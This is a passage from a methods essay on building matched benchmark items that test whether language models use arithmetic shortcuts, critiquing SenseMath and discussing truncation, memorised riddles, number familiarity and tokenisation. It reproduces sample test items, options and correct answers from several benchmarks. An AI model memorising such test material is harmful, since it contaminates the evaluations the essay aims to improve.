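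Zhuang and colleagues also balance the position of the right answer across A, B, C and D. The balance has to hold within each version, not just overall. Suppose a model can't solve 20% of the items in each version and answers A to all of them. If A is right for 40% of these items in the strong version but 25% in the control version, this habit alone gives the strong version a 3-point advantage. Giving the right answer the same letter in every version in a family would prevent this.

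A simple program that applies each category's shortcut without doing exact arithmetic scored at least 70% on strong items and about 25% on controls, which is what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the intended shortcuts mostly work on strong items and fail on controls.

The program's score of about 25% on the controls is much weaker evidence that they have no easy route, because the program tries only the shortcuts for an item's own category. If it looks for a factor near 100 in 47 × 40, it finds none and has to guess, however easy the problem is. The average could also hide a category with bad controls. If the program scored 50% on one category's controls and 25% on the other seven, its overall score would be 28%, which a paper could still describe as "about 25%". It would be better to run every shortcut on every control and report the results by category.

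### An audit of the four printed pairs

In the four printed pairs shown earlier, every control breaks the rule about hard numbers and has an easy route:

| Printed control | Rules it breaks | An easy route |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 40 | 40 is a multiple of 10 | 47 × 4 = 188, then add a zero |
| 71 + 28 − 118 | 118 has three digits and ends in 18 | Only the right option has the right last digit |
| 20 + 93 + ? = 59 + 49 | 20 and 93 are outside the range; the template has changed | 59 + 49 is 2 less than 60 + 50 |
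| 33 × 87 | 87 is outside the range | Every wrong option is above 33 × 90 |

The first control, 47 × 40, has no useful structure near 100, as intended, but 47 is 3 less than 50, so one can work out 50 × 40 − 3 × 40 = 2,000 − 120 = 1,880. This is almost the same trick that the strong version, 98 × 34, is meant to test. The wrong options also break the rule about shared digits in both versions. For 98 × 34, they are 3,322, 3,342 and 3,352, which share only the last digit with the correct answer, 3,332, not the last two.

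In the second pair, 71 + 28 − 27 becomes 71 + 28 − 118, which has a longer number and a negative answer, so ordinary computation is probably harder too. A better control would be 71 + 28 − 46 = 53. It has the same first two numbers, only two-digit numbers and a positive answer, and neither it nor 71 + 28 − 27 requires carrying or borrowing when worked from left to right.

The options for the printed control have another fault. The wrong answers, −1, −11 and −31, all end in 1, while the right answer is −19, so a model could pick it as the odd one out without reading the question. Python's remainder operator may have caused this. It gives 1 for −19 divided by 10, so a program that used it to copy the right answer's last digit would have copied a 1 instead of a 9.

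The equation pair is the most uneven. The control has an extra number and a negative answer, and its blank is also on the other side. In the strong version, 23 + 22 = ? + 18, a shortcut saves little work. The printed shortcut, moving the 18 across to get 23 + 22 − 18, is just the standard calculation. Comparing the numbers is slightly easier, since 22 is 4 more than 18 and the blank must therefore be 4 more than 23. A clearer pair would be 23 + 22 = ? + 21 and 23 + 22 = ? + 14. Comparing the numbers in the first shows that the blank is 1 more than 23, but in the second it saves almost no work. The standard calculation is equally simple in both (45 − 21 and 45 − 14).

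The last pair tests whether a model can rule out options. The control is 33 × 87, with options of 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. According to the printed note, "no elimination" is possible, but a solver can rule out all three wrong options. The product must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, and this rules out 2,973 and 3,187. Both factors are multiples of 3, so the product must be a multiple of 9, which rules out 3,031. A faster way to rule out all three is to notice that 33 × 87 is less than 33 × 90 = 2,970.

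Wrong options of 2,691, 2,781 and 2,961 would block all of these checks. They differ from 2,871 by multiples of 90, so they have the same last digit and are also multiples of 9, and they are all below 2,970. The pair still wouldn't be well matched, because the strong version, 70 × 16, is easy to compute directly as 7 × 16 with a zero added. A model that ignored the options would probably do better on it than on 33 × 87.

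Controls like these could also affect the task that tests whether models can tell if a problem has a shortcut. Zhuang and colleagues asked whether mental maths or "a clever observation" would be significantly faster than computing step by step. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B answered yes for every control, which the researchers treat as a failure to recognise when shortcuts don't apply. But yes is a sensible answer for 47 × 40. The filtered set of 251 items used for this task may have left out some of the worst controls, but the question should still have asked about the particular shortcut that the control was meant to block.

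These four pairs may not be typical of the benchmark. Zhuang and colleagues have released the two-digit items as a data file. Most of the tests above take only a few lines of code, so anyone planning to use the benchmark can count the failures and drop the families that contain them.

### When language models write the pairs

Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether models could write matched pairs themselves. Each prompt described a category, gave an example pair with explanations, and asked for a new strong version and control. A program then checked six things: whether each of the two answers was right, whether the strong version contained the shortcut, whether the control blocked it, whether the two versions matched, and whether the pair was new and had the right digit length. Each of the five models received 96 prompts.

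| Model | Shortcut exists | Strong answer right | Control answer right | Control blocks shortcut | Versions match | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66% | 65% | 73% | 87% | 76% | 23 of 96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 69% | 64% | 83% | 71% | 19 of 96 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67% | 70% | 79% | 80% | 75% | 17 of 96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 58% | 48% | 82% | 73% | 9 of 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 51% | 46% | 83% | 52% | 2 of 96 |

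The most common failure, in 46% of cases on average, was that the shortcut did not exist in the strong version, compared with about 38% for a wrong answer to either version. The totals are low partly because so many things were required at once. If Qwen3-30B's failures on the different checks were unrelated, it would pass all the checks in the table about 21% of the time. It actually passed everything 24% of the time.

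Some of the shortcuts counted as missing are present but of the wrong kind. In the magnitude-estimation category, the shortcut is to round each number to a power of ten. GPT-4o-mini proposed 4,800 × 2,100 and suggested rounding it to 5,000 × 2,000, which gives 10,000,000. This is within 1% of the exact answer, but the pair failed because 5,000 and 2,000 are not powers of ten. Failing the pair is fair if the aim is to test whether models can follow the category's definition, but it doesn't show that the model failed to find an easy way to estimate the product. Llama-3.1-8B made a clearer mistake by rounding 8,500 × 9,600 to 10,000 × 10,000, which is more than 22% too high.

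The check on controls has the opposite problem, since it can pass a control that still has an easy shortcut. Qwen3-8B's control, 3,125 × 7,680, passed as blocking the shortcut. Neither number is close to a power of ten, but 3,125 × 8 is 25,000, so the product is 25,000 × 960, or 24,000,000. The high pass rates in the "control blocks shortcut" column may therefore be weak evidence that the controls were hard.

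The answer checks also seem to have been too lenient. Zhuang and colleagues print one pair from each model, and four of the five controls have a wrong product that the program marked as right. The control in Qwen3-30B's pair, the only pair of the five that passed every check, gives 4,321 × 5,678 as 24,537,538 instead of 24,534,638. All four errors are smaller than 0.1%, while the one printed answer that failed was off by about 1.5%, so the program probably allowed some margin. An exact check would presumably have lowered the pass rates further. The strong version in Qwen3-30B's pair also uses the five-digit number 10,200, although the task called for four digits.

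A designer can avoid many of these failures by asking a model only for ideas and having a program compute the answers, test for every known shortcut and build the wrong options. Balepur and colleagues found that the model-written options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular general-knowledge benchmark, lowered accuracy as intended, but that some were implausible and some questions had more than one right answer.

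## Checking that the versions are equally hard without the strategy

A program can match only the features its author thought of, so someone still has to check that the finished versions are equally hard. The most direct way is to forbid the shortcut and see whether the gap between strong versions and controls closes. In the earlier example, a model scores 80% on the strong versions and 61% on the controls. If it scores 70% on both when it has to compute everything, the versions are equally hard to compute, and the shortcut probably caused the 19-point gap. If it still scores 80% and 61%, the strong versions are easier even without the shortcut. The gap that remains when the shortcut is forbidden is the controlled direct effect from the four-way split.

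A designer can't avoid this check by keeping the numbers the same, because a shortcut can depend on them. For example, 98 × 14 has a shortcut only because 98 is close to 100. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) keeps the numbers and changes only how each problem is presented, on the ground that changing the numbers "modifies the mathematical constraints themselves".

### The choice/no-choice method

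The idea of imposing a strategy comes from psychology. Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, studied how 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds chose between mental calculation, a calculator, and pencil and paper. They introduced the *choice/no-choice method*. In the choice phase, people pick a strategy for each problem. The no-choice phase has one condition for each strategy, and people must use that strategy on every problem in the condition.

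The no-choice phase removes a *selection bias*. When people choose their own methods, a method they save for easy problems will look better than it is. Fagginger Auer (2016), in *Solving multiplication and division problems*, measured this bias with 162 Dutch children aged 11 and 12. When the children could choose, they got 60% right with mental calculation and 66% right with written calculation. When they had to use each method on every problem, they got 53% and 66%. The difference was smaller with free choice (6 percentage points instead of 13), at least partly because the children used mental calculation more often on easier problems, choosing it 56% of the time for problems like 47 ÷ 2 but only 18% of the time for problems like 308 ÷ 14.

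The same bias can affect a model's free responses, as in the earlier example where it used the shortcut only on easy items. The method is easier to use with models than with children, because a model can get the identical problem each time. The children would have remembered a problem they had already solved, so Fagginger Auer wrote three versions of each one, rotated them across the conditions, and checked that they were about equally hard (the children got 62%, 62% and 59% right).

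One weakness of the method is that it limits people to a few strategies. Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018), in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, point out that the best strategy for a particular problem may not be among them. The categories can also be too broad. "Written calculation" covers several procedures, and forcing children to write could change which one they use. Fagginger Auer found a similar mix of procedures whether the children chose to write or had to. The same comparison is worth making with models, because under a ban we measure how hard the versions are by whatever method the model then uses, and it may compute differently when left alone.

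*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) also imposed strategies on language models, using logic puzzles, and found that no strategy was consistently best. Picking the best strategy for each puzzle would have raised accuracy by up to 40 points, but some of that gain must be luck, because a model that gets several attempts at a puzzle will sometimes solve it by chance.

Encouraging a strategy is much weaker than imposing it. In *Dutch sixth graders' use of shortcut strategies in solving multidigit arithmetic problems*, Hickendorff (2017) gave 648 pupils problems designed to invite shortcuts, such as 7 × 54.95. They used shortcuts only 6% to 21% of the time, depending on the operation. Telling them to look closely at the numbers and compute cleverly increased shortcut use for addition and multiplication but not for subtraction or division. SenseMath's shortcut prompt also only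 encourages the strategy. So SenseMath has one no-choice condition, the computation prompt, but no matching condition in which the model has to use the shortcut.

### What happened when SenseMath forbade shortcuts

Besides forbidding shortcuts, SenseMath's computation prompt asks for "precise, step-by-step arithmetic" and tells the model to show every computation "digit by digit". Zhuang and colleagues use it mainly to show that models can stop using shortcuts when told to. With four-digit numbers, their classifier found shortcuts in at most 9% of any model's responses to strong items. The scores can also serve as a test of matching:

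| Model, four-digit numbers | Neutral prompt: strong | Control | Gap | Computation prompt: strong | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88 | 76 | 12 | 91 | 90 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 65 | 13 | 90.5 | 87.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 65 | 9 | 53 | 44 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68 | 56 | 12 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 58 | 8 | 46 | 40 | 6 |

The two GPT models' gaps shrank from 12 and 13 points to about 1 and 3, as expected if the versions are well matched. With 400 items of each version, the remaining gaps are uncertain by about 4 points either way. A mismatch in difficulty therefore can't explain all of the original gap, at least for the kind of computing these models did under this prompt.

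The other three models' gaps closed much less or not at all. But their scores also fell sharply, and Zhuang and colleagues report that many of the models' responses hit the length limit, so these results are little evidence of whether the versions are equally hard without the strategy.

The two-digit controls may be slightly easier than the strong items. Under the computation prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55% on strong items and 61% on controls, Qwen3-30B scored 89% and 92%, and Qwen3-8B scored 91% and 92%. Each difference could be due to chance, but all three models scored higher on controls, as expected, because the rule for generating controls tends to produce multiplications with fewer carries.

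### Extra effort

Unexpectedly, the GPT models' gaps closed as their control scores rose. If shortcuts had been helping on strong items, banning them should have lowered the strong scores towards the control scores. Siegler and Lemaire found that people did worse when they had no choice of method. But GPT-4.1-mini's strong score rose from 88% to 91%, and its control score from 76% to 90%. GPT-4o-mini's control score rose from 65% to about 87%.

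Some of this could come from giving up shortcuts that didn't work. Similarly, the weaker pupils in Fagginger Auer's experiment got 40% right on problems where they had chosen mental calculation, compared with 50% on the parallel problems where they had to write. But according to the classifier, GPT-4.1-mini used shortcuts on only 1% of controls under the neutral prompt, so giving them up can explain at most 1 point of its 14-point rise. GPT-4o-mini used them on 18% of controls. Even if all those responses were wrong and became right, its score would have risen by 18 points, not the observed 22. Unless the classifier missed a lot of shortcuts, both models must also have computed more accurately. This isn't surprising, since the prompt tells them to be precise and to write out every step.

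The prompt therefore changes effort as well as strategy, so the difference between a model's scores under the two prompts doesn't measure how much shortcuts help. If it did, GPT-4.1-mini's scores on the strong versions would imply that shortcuts lower its performance by 3 points.

The matching test is less vulnerable because it compares two versions under the same prompt, but extra care can still hide a mismatch. Suppose that a strong version takes 10 steps to compute, its control takes 14, and any error makes the answer wrong. With a 3% chance of an error at each step, a model would correctly answer 74% of strong versions and 65% of controls. If more care cuts that chance to 0.7%, the model would correctly answer 93% and 91%. The gap almost disappears, although the controls still take 40% more steps.

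Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1-mini made twice as many errors on controls as on strong items. Under the computation prompt it made only 1.1 times as many, so the versions still look well matched for this model. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio fell only from 1.6 to 1.3, so its 3-point gap is weaker evidence of good matching than it seems, although the small number of errors makes the ratio uncertain.

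A better experiment would add a prompt that asks for the same precision and written steps but allows any method. Comparing it with the neutral prompt would show the effect of extra care, and comparing it with the computation prompt would come closer to showing the effect of the ban alone.

### Why the gap grew at eight digits

The result was very different with eight-digit numbers, where the computation prompt widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap between strong items and controls from 15 points to 31. The model scored 80% on strong items and 65% on controls under the neutral prompt, and 60% and 29% under the computation prompt. If the versions were equally hard to compute and the model had followed the prompt, the gap should have closed.

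The model didn't always follow the instructions. The classifier found shortcuts in 18% of its responses to strong items and in none of its responses to controls. Even if every one of those shortcuts gave a right answer where computing would have given a wrong one, they would add only 18 points to the strong score, leaving at least 13 points of the gap unexplained. The classifier may have missed some shortcuts, since a model can write out steps after finding the answer by a shortcut, but it would have to have missed many to explain the remaining gap.

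The strong versions may also actually be easier to compute at this length, because a factor just below a power of ten has many repeated digits. To multiply 47,382,615 by 99,999,998 by hand, a person can work out 9 × 47,382,615 = 426,443,535 once and copy it, shifted as needed, for seven of the eight rows. With a factor such as 73,518,264, all eight rows are different. A model that copies a row is still multiplying digit by digit, so a classifier could reasonably count this as computation. Two-digit strong versions don't have this advantage, because 98 and 73 both have two different digits. Versions that are equally hard with short numbers can therefore differ in difficulty with longer ones, so a designer has to repeat the test at every length.

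I suspect that neither of these explanations matters as much as the limit on how much the model could write.

### Responses that ran out of room

Under the computation prompt, SenseMath's 512-token cap cut off 30–60% of responses from the open-weight models (Qwen and Llama). A response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that this lowered those models' scores. They don't report the cutoff rate for the GPT models, which had the same cap.

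Multiplying two eight-digit numbers digit by digit takes 64 single-digit products. With 512 tokens, that allows eight tokens per product, with none left for adding up the rows or giving the answer. Two four-digit numbers take only 16 products, which allows 32 tokens for each. So it makes sense that GPT-4.1-mini could follow the instruction at four digits but have difficulty at eight.

Its scores fit this explanation. It got 83% of the same eight-digit controls right under the shortcut prompt, which asks for brief reasoning, so it was able to solve most of them. Two of the eight categories, near-cancellation and equations, need only addition and subtraction and should fit easily within the cap. A model that got all of those right and ran out of room on everything else would score 25%, close to its 29%. Its control score was higher at sixteen digits, at 36%, even though the calculations are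 longer. The classifier found shortcuts in 26% of those responses, so the model may have given up on the full calculation and estimated, which at least produces an answer.

Truncation can produce the same score gap as a strategy effect. Suppose a model gets 90% of its finished responses right on both versions, but the cap cuts off 33% of its responses to strong items and 68% of its responses to controls. It would score 60% and 29%, as GPT-4.1-mini did. The cap would cut off fewer responses to strong items if those responses were shorter, which could happen because the model copies repeated rows or occasionally takes a shortcut.

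The same thing can happen under a neutral prompt. If a shortcut helps a model finish within the token cap, it does cause the right answer, but only because of the cap. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, the benefit might vanish. A researcher who wants to know whether a model calculates better with shortcuts should not count that benefit.

Scores near or below 25%, the level of guessing, are a warning sign. Qwen3-30B scored 20% on four-digit controls under the computation prompt, compared with 56% under the neutral one. At eight digits it scored 24% on the strong, weak and control versions alike, so there was no gap between them, but only because the model could no longer solve any of them.

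A similar dispute arose over a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles above a certain size. One puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 moves for 10 disks. Critics argued that the models had hit their output limits. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so they concluded that output limits explained only some of the failures.

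Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that some of the original river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, no more than five pairs of characters can cross under the puzzle's rules, but the Apple researchers had tested larger numbers. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the model solved some with 100 pairs. An impossible item looks the same as a very hard one in a table of scores, so every version needs a verified solution.

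For a benchmark like SenseMath, a researcher can easily fix this by reporting how many responses to each version hit the length cap and running those items again with a much higher cap. The software that runs a model usually reports whether a response ended by itself or was cut off. Excluding the truncated responses would work less well, because the remaining controls would be mostly the short and easy ones.

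### When one version is harder by design

Banning the strategy works as a check in arithmetic because a model can always solve both versions by ordinary computation instead, but in harder mathematics there is often no such alternative.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had 12 PhD students write two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of American competition problems. Both edits are as small as possible, but the original method still works after the "simple" edit and no longer works after the "hard" one. Both edits change the answer, so a model can't succeed by reciting the original answer.

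This resembles a strong version and a control, but the hard edits are harder by design. Huang and colleagues asked for problems that need deeper understanding and "harder problem-solving skills", so the editors raised the degree of polynomials, for instance, or made numbers too large for brute force. All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the drop matters more than the scores themselves. The scores alone can't show whether o1-mini was wrongly applying the old method or the new problems were too hard for it.

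To find out, Huang and colleagues read the errors. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a particular order, and the first and third must sit next to the second. Only two of the six orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of its mistakes to this confusion.

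They looked at 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved the original or the simple edit, and judged that 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from misapplying a remembered method. For o1-mini, such failures made up just over 20% of all the problems, so misapplied methods would account for about 8 points, or half of the 16.5-point drop between simple and hard edits. This estimate is very rough because, with 8 cases out of 20, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%, which would mean 4 to 13 points. It also depends on the judgement of whoever read the responses.

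Two approaches rely less on reading. The first is to choose hard edits for which the old method gives a particular wrong answer, like 1/12 above, and count how often the model gives it. Gilmore did this with children, using control problems with a repeated number. The second is to keep the problem fixed and make the model more likely to use the old method. Huang and colleagues gave models the original problem and its solution as a worked example and found that this could lower performance on the hard version. The hard version is the same with and without the example, so its difficulty can't explain the drop.

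### Checks on the problems themselves

A designer can find many mismatches without running a model. SenseMath describes a program that uses only shortcuts. A program that only computes, with a small chance of error at each step, would be just as useful. If this program scores higher on one version, that version is easier to compute.

With a 2% chance of a slip in each single-digit product and each carry, such a program would get 98 × 34 right about 85% of the time, because the problem has four products and four carries. It would get SenseMath's printed control, 47 × 40, right about 94% of the time, because that problem has only two products and one carry. The 2% rate is arbitrary, and models don't necessarily make mistakes in this way, but the bias clearly favors the control. The program's accuracy on the two versions, averaged over all the families, should be about equal.

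The length of the answer matters too, because each extra digit is another chance to go wrong. A factor near 100 gives the longest products. For example, 98 × 14 is 1,372, while 53 × 14 is 742. A designer can require the two answers to have the same number of digits, or at least check that the average lengths are the same.

Multiple-choice options can make one version more tolerant of small arithmetic errors. In SenseMath's printed pair on ruling out options, the strong version is 70 × 16 = 1,120, and one of the wrong options is 1,123. The control is 33 × 87 = 2,871, and the nearest wrong option is 2,973. A solver whose result is 3 too high will pick the wrong option in the strong version. The same error in the control gives 2,874, which isn't an option, and the nearest option is the right answer. To prevent this, the wrong options in both versions should differ from the right answer by about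 the same percentage.

Psychologists also avoid numerical coincidences. In their subtraction problems, Caviola and colleagues used no numbers ending in 0 or 5, no numbers with a repeated digit, such as 66, and no pairs with the same digit in the same column, such as 64 − 24. They deliberately varied borrowing and the number of digits, since both are known to affect difficulty. Strong versions can't always follow these rules, since a long number just below a power of ten will contain repeated 9s. The designer should then at least record the difference and check whether it predicts errors under the computation prompt.

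Difficulty is much harder to judge by looking when the problems aren't arithmetic. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) describe an earlier attempt to predict the difficulty of 12,038 medical licensing questions from their text. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with actual difficulty, so they explained about 10% of the variation. Xiong, Walker and Jiang had Claude Opus 5 write guidelines for judging difficulty, based on questions with known results, but the guidelines didn't consistently improve models' judgements. By contrast, they also describe a study of primary school maths and reading questions in which correlations reached as high as 0.87 when a model rated each question on a fixed list of features. Counting carries is a reasonable check for multiplication, but for a riddle or a medical question, the only reliable check may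 be to have people try both versions.

People will use the shortcut too, so their solution rates can mislead in the same way as a model's. Half of the participants could solve the problems however they like, while the other half could be required to do long multiplication on paper. If the second group finds the versions equally hard, that supports the matching, but only for people, because models sometimes do worse on the version that people find easier, as they do with some altered riddles.

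## Checking that one version is not simply more familiar to the model

Two versions of a problem can be equally hard for people but not for a model, because one version, or its numbers and words, may have appeared much more often in the model's training data. The model may have memorized a famous problem and its answer, or it may handle common numbers more accurately than rare ones. It also reads text as *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words or groups of digits, and two similar numbers can be split into tokens differently. If the versions differ systematically in any of these ways, the difference is a confound that people who try the problems may not notice.

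### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet for *The Riddle Riddle* and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The intended answer is that Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered copy, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. If the strategy is to look for a trick, the original riddle is a strong version and the altered copy is its control.

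Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three riddles and three copies.

| | Riddles | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

This reversal rules out the simplest explanation of the models' low scores, that the copies are harder for everyone. If the edits had made the copies confusing, people should have done badly on them too. All nine models did worse on the copies, and 90.8% of their errors there came from looking for a trick.

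The reversal doesn't show why the models looked for a trick. A model may recall the answer to the original riddle, or it may treat anything that sounds like a riddle as a riddle. The wording could also mislead it, since "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining.

The difference between people and models may also come from how familiar each was with the riddles. The researchers dropped eight responses from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining people were mostly solving riddles new to them, while the models had probably seen many of the riddles in training. People who had learned the 30 riddles beforehand might fall for the copies as well.

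### What the models remembered

To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the most, each completing 13 of the 30 riddles (43%) nearly verbatim.

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the copy. For a rise of one standard deviation in recall, the *odds ratio*, the factor by which the odds of a right answer change, was 1.43 for riddles and 0.76 for copies. Starting from the models' average scores, such a rise would take the chance of success from about 85% to 89% on a riddle and from about 51% to 44% on its copy. This is good evidence that memory contributes to the gap, because greater general ability should raise both scores.

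Verbatim memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3.5 397B reproduced only one riddle nearly verbatim, but scored 73.5% on riddles and 50.7% on copies. It closely paraphrased many of the riddles, so it may have known the answers without the exact wording. A model can also remember a riddle and still notice that the copy is different. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled equally many riddles, but Claude scored 35% on the copies and Gemini scored 86%. Claude looked for a trick in about 78% of the copies, and Gemini in about 3%.

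All nine models ran with their reasoning modes off, so the results show how they perform with little chance to reason before answering. They might do much better on the copies if they could reason for longer.

Some items also had more than one valid answer, although the researchers had planned to accept only one. In one riddle, for example, the cowboy could also ride out on Monday on a horse named Sunday. Accepting valid alternatives raised people's score on the riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%, but the reversal appeared under both scoring rules.

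At least one copy fails to separate the strategies. The original asks whether a circle, a square or a triangle is largest, and the answer is "triangle" because the word has the most letters. The copy offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. "Rectangle" is both the largest shape and the longest word, so a model that looks for the trick still gets it right. This makes the models' gap look smaller than it should.

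### The same logic in new words

A more direct test of familiarity is to keep the logic of an altered problem but reword it so it no longer resembles the original. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this with well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. Changing 13 to 15 makes the puzzle trivial, because every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. The reworded version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch teams in the same way.

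On 64 such puzzles, nine models averaged 68% on the originals, 52% on the trivial versions and 62% on the reworded trivial versions. Every model did better after the rewording, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. The rewording kept the logic the same, so the 10-point difference most likely arose because the trivial versions looked like famous puzzles. However, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the rewording before people checked it, so it may also have made the problems clearer to models.

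Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found similar errors in *PHANTOM RECALL*. They tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 famous puzzles, and the models often gave remembered solutions. Much stronger models have appeared since both studies, but a designer can run the same comparison on any model.

### Common numbers

Arithmetic problems written by a program have no famous originals, but a model may still have seen them. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large model could have seen most of their products in training. There are about 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so the model has to work out almost any product it is given. Products such as 98 × 14 may be especially familiar, because lessons on this shortcut tend to use numbers just below 100.

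Numbers also differ in familiarity. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate the numbers in training text. It cites evidence that arithmetic accuracy depends more on how often the numbers appear in that text than on model size. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2022 and warns that number frequency and tokenisation can both distort comparisons of numerical answers. The effect of frequency may arise partly because models represent some numbers less precisely than others. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that the precision of these representations explains a large part of models' errors in elementary arithmetic.

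Zhuang and colleagues deliberately avoided round and nearly round numbers in SenseMath's controls, so one version may be more familiar to the model than another. But this doesn't necessarily favour the strong versions. The number 100 is round and common, but 98 is neither round nor especially small, and it could be rarer than 73 in some training texts.

The numbers that models produce show how hard it is to guess the direction of a bias:

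- In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models giving investment advice without web search chose multiples of 5 for 89% to 100% of their percentages.
- In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models trained to follow instructions almost never chose a multiple of ten when picking a number from a range up to 100. Models without that training showed little or no such avoidance.
- *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that a model completing number sequences was more accurate when the last digit was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9, which matches the excess of small digits in training text.

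The last finding is a reason to compare the digits of the answers as well as those of the problems.

Round numbers can also be easier because they take less work. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) predicts accuracy from the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. This gives 5 × 3 = 15 for 100 × 14 and 5 × 5 = 25 for 137 × 14, so a model should do better on the first even if it has seen both equally often. The measure is 16 for both 98 × 14 and 73 × 14, so it predicts no difference between them.

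Familiarity is a confound if the model would do better on 98 × 14 even without the shortcut, for example because it has memorized the answer, 1,372. Familiarity with 100 is not a confound if it helps only through the shortcut, because the strong version is meant to let the model rewrite 98 as 100 − 2 and use the easy product 100 × 14.

Forbidding the shortcut also partly tests for familiarity, because a model that remembers a product should still do better on the strong version. Memory should help most with two-digit numbers, but on those, three of SenseMath's models did no better on the strong versions than on the controls when told to compute without the shortcut. Familiarity therefore probably helped little, unless the controls were easier because they needed fewer carries, which would have hidden its effect.

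### How numbers split into tokens

If a model received 98 as one token and 73 as two, the versions would differ even though both numbers have two digits. Current models mostly avoid this. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B groups the digits of longer numbers in threes from the left, so 1998 becomes 199 and 8, and 1943 becomes 194 and 3. Two numbers of the same length therefore split in the same way, so tokenisation gives no advantage to a number near 100. Tokenisers without such rules may keep a common number whole and split a rarer one, so token counts are still worth checking.

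The answers are more likely to differ in how they are split into tokens. Llama's tokenizer splits 1,372, the answer to 98 × 14, into 137 and 2, but keeps 742, the answer to 53 × 14, as a single token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that the tokens a model writes matter more than those it reads. A model that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits at once, while a model that writes one digit per token can work them out in turn.

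In one experiment, small models were trained to add three-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that carrying ran from left to right. Among the best versions of each model, those that read and wrote single digits averaged 100% accuracy, compared with 85% for those that used whole numbers. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), single-digit tokens let a small model reach 90% accuracy in arithmetic after a median of 31 million training tokens, compared with 205 million when each number was one token.

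These differences matter most when comparing models. If the gap between strong versions and controls is larger for Llama than for Qwen, the reason may be how Llama splits numbers rather than how it chooses strategies. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models that split them differently without pointing this out. They recommend reporting the splitting method and, where possible, comparing models that share it.

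Formatting can also matter. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that some models do as well or better when numbers have correctly placed commas. Either all the versions in a family should therefore use commas or none should.

### Rare words in minimal pairs

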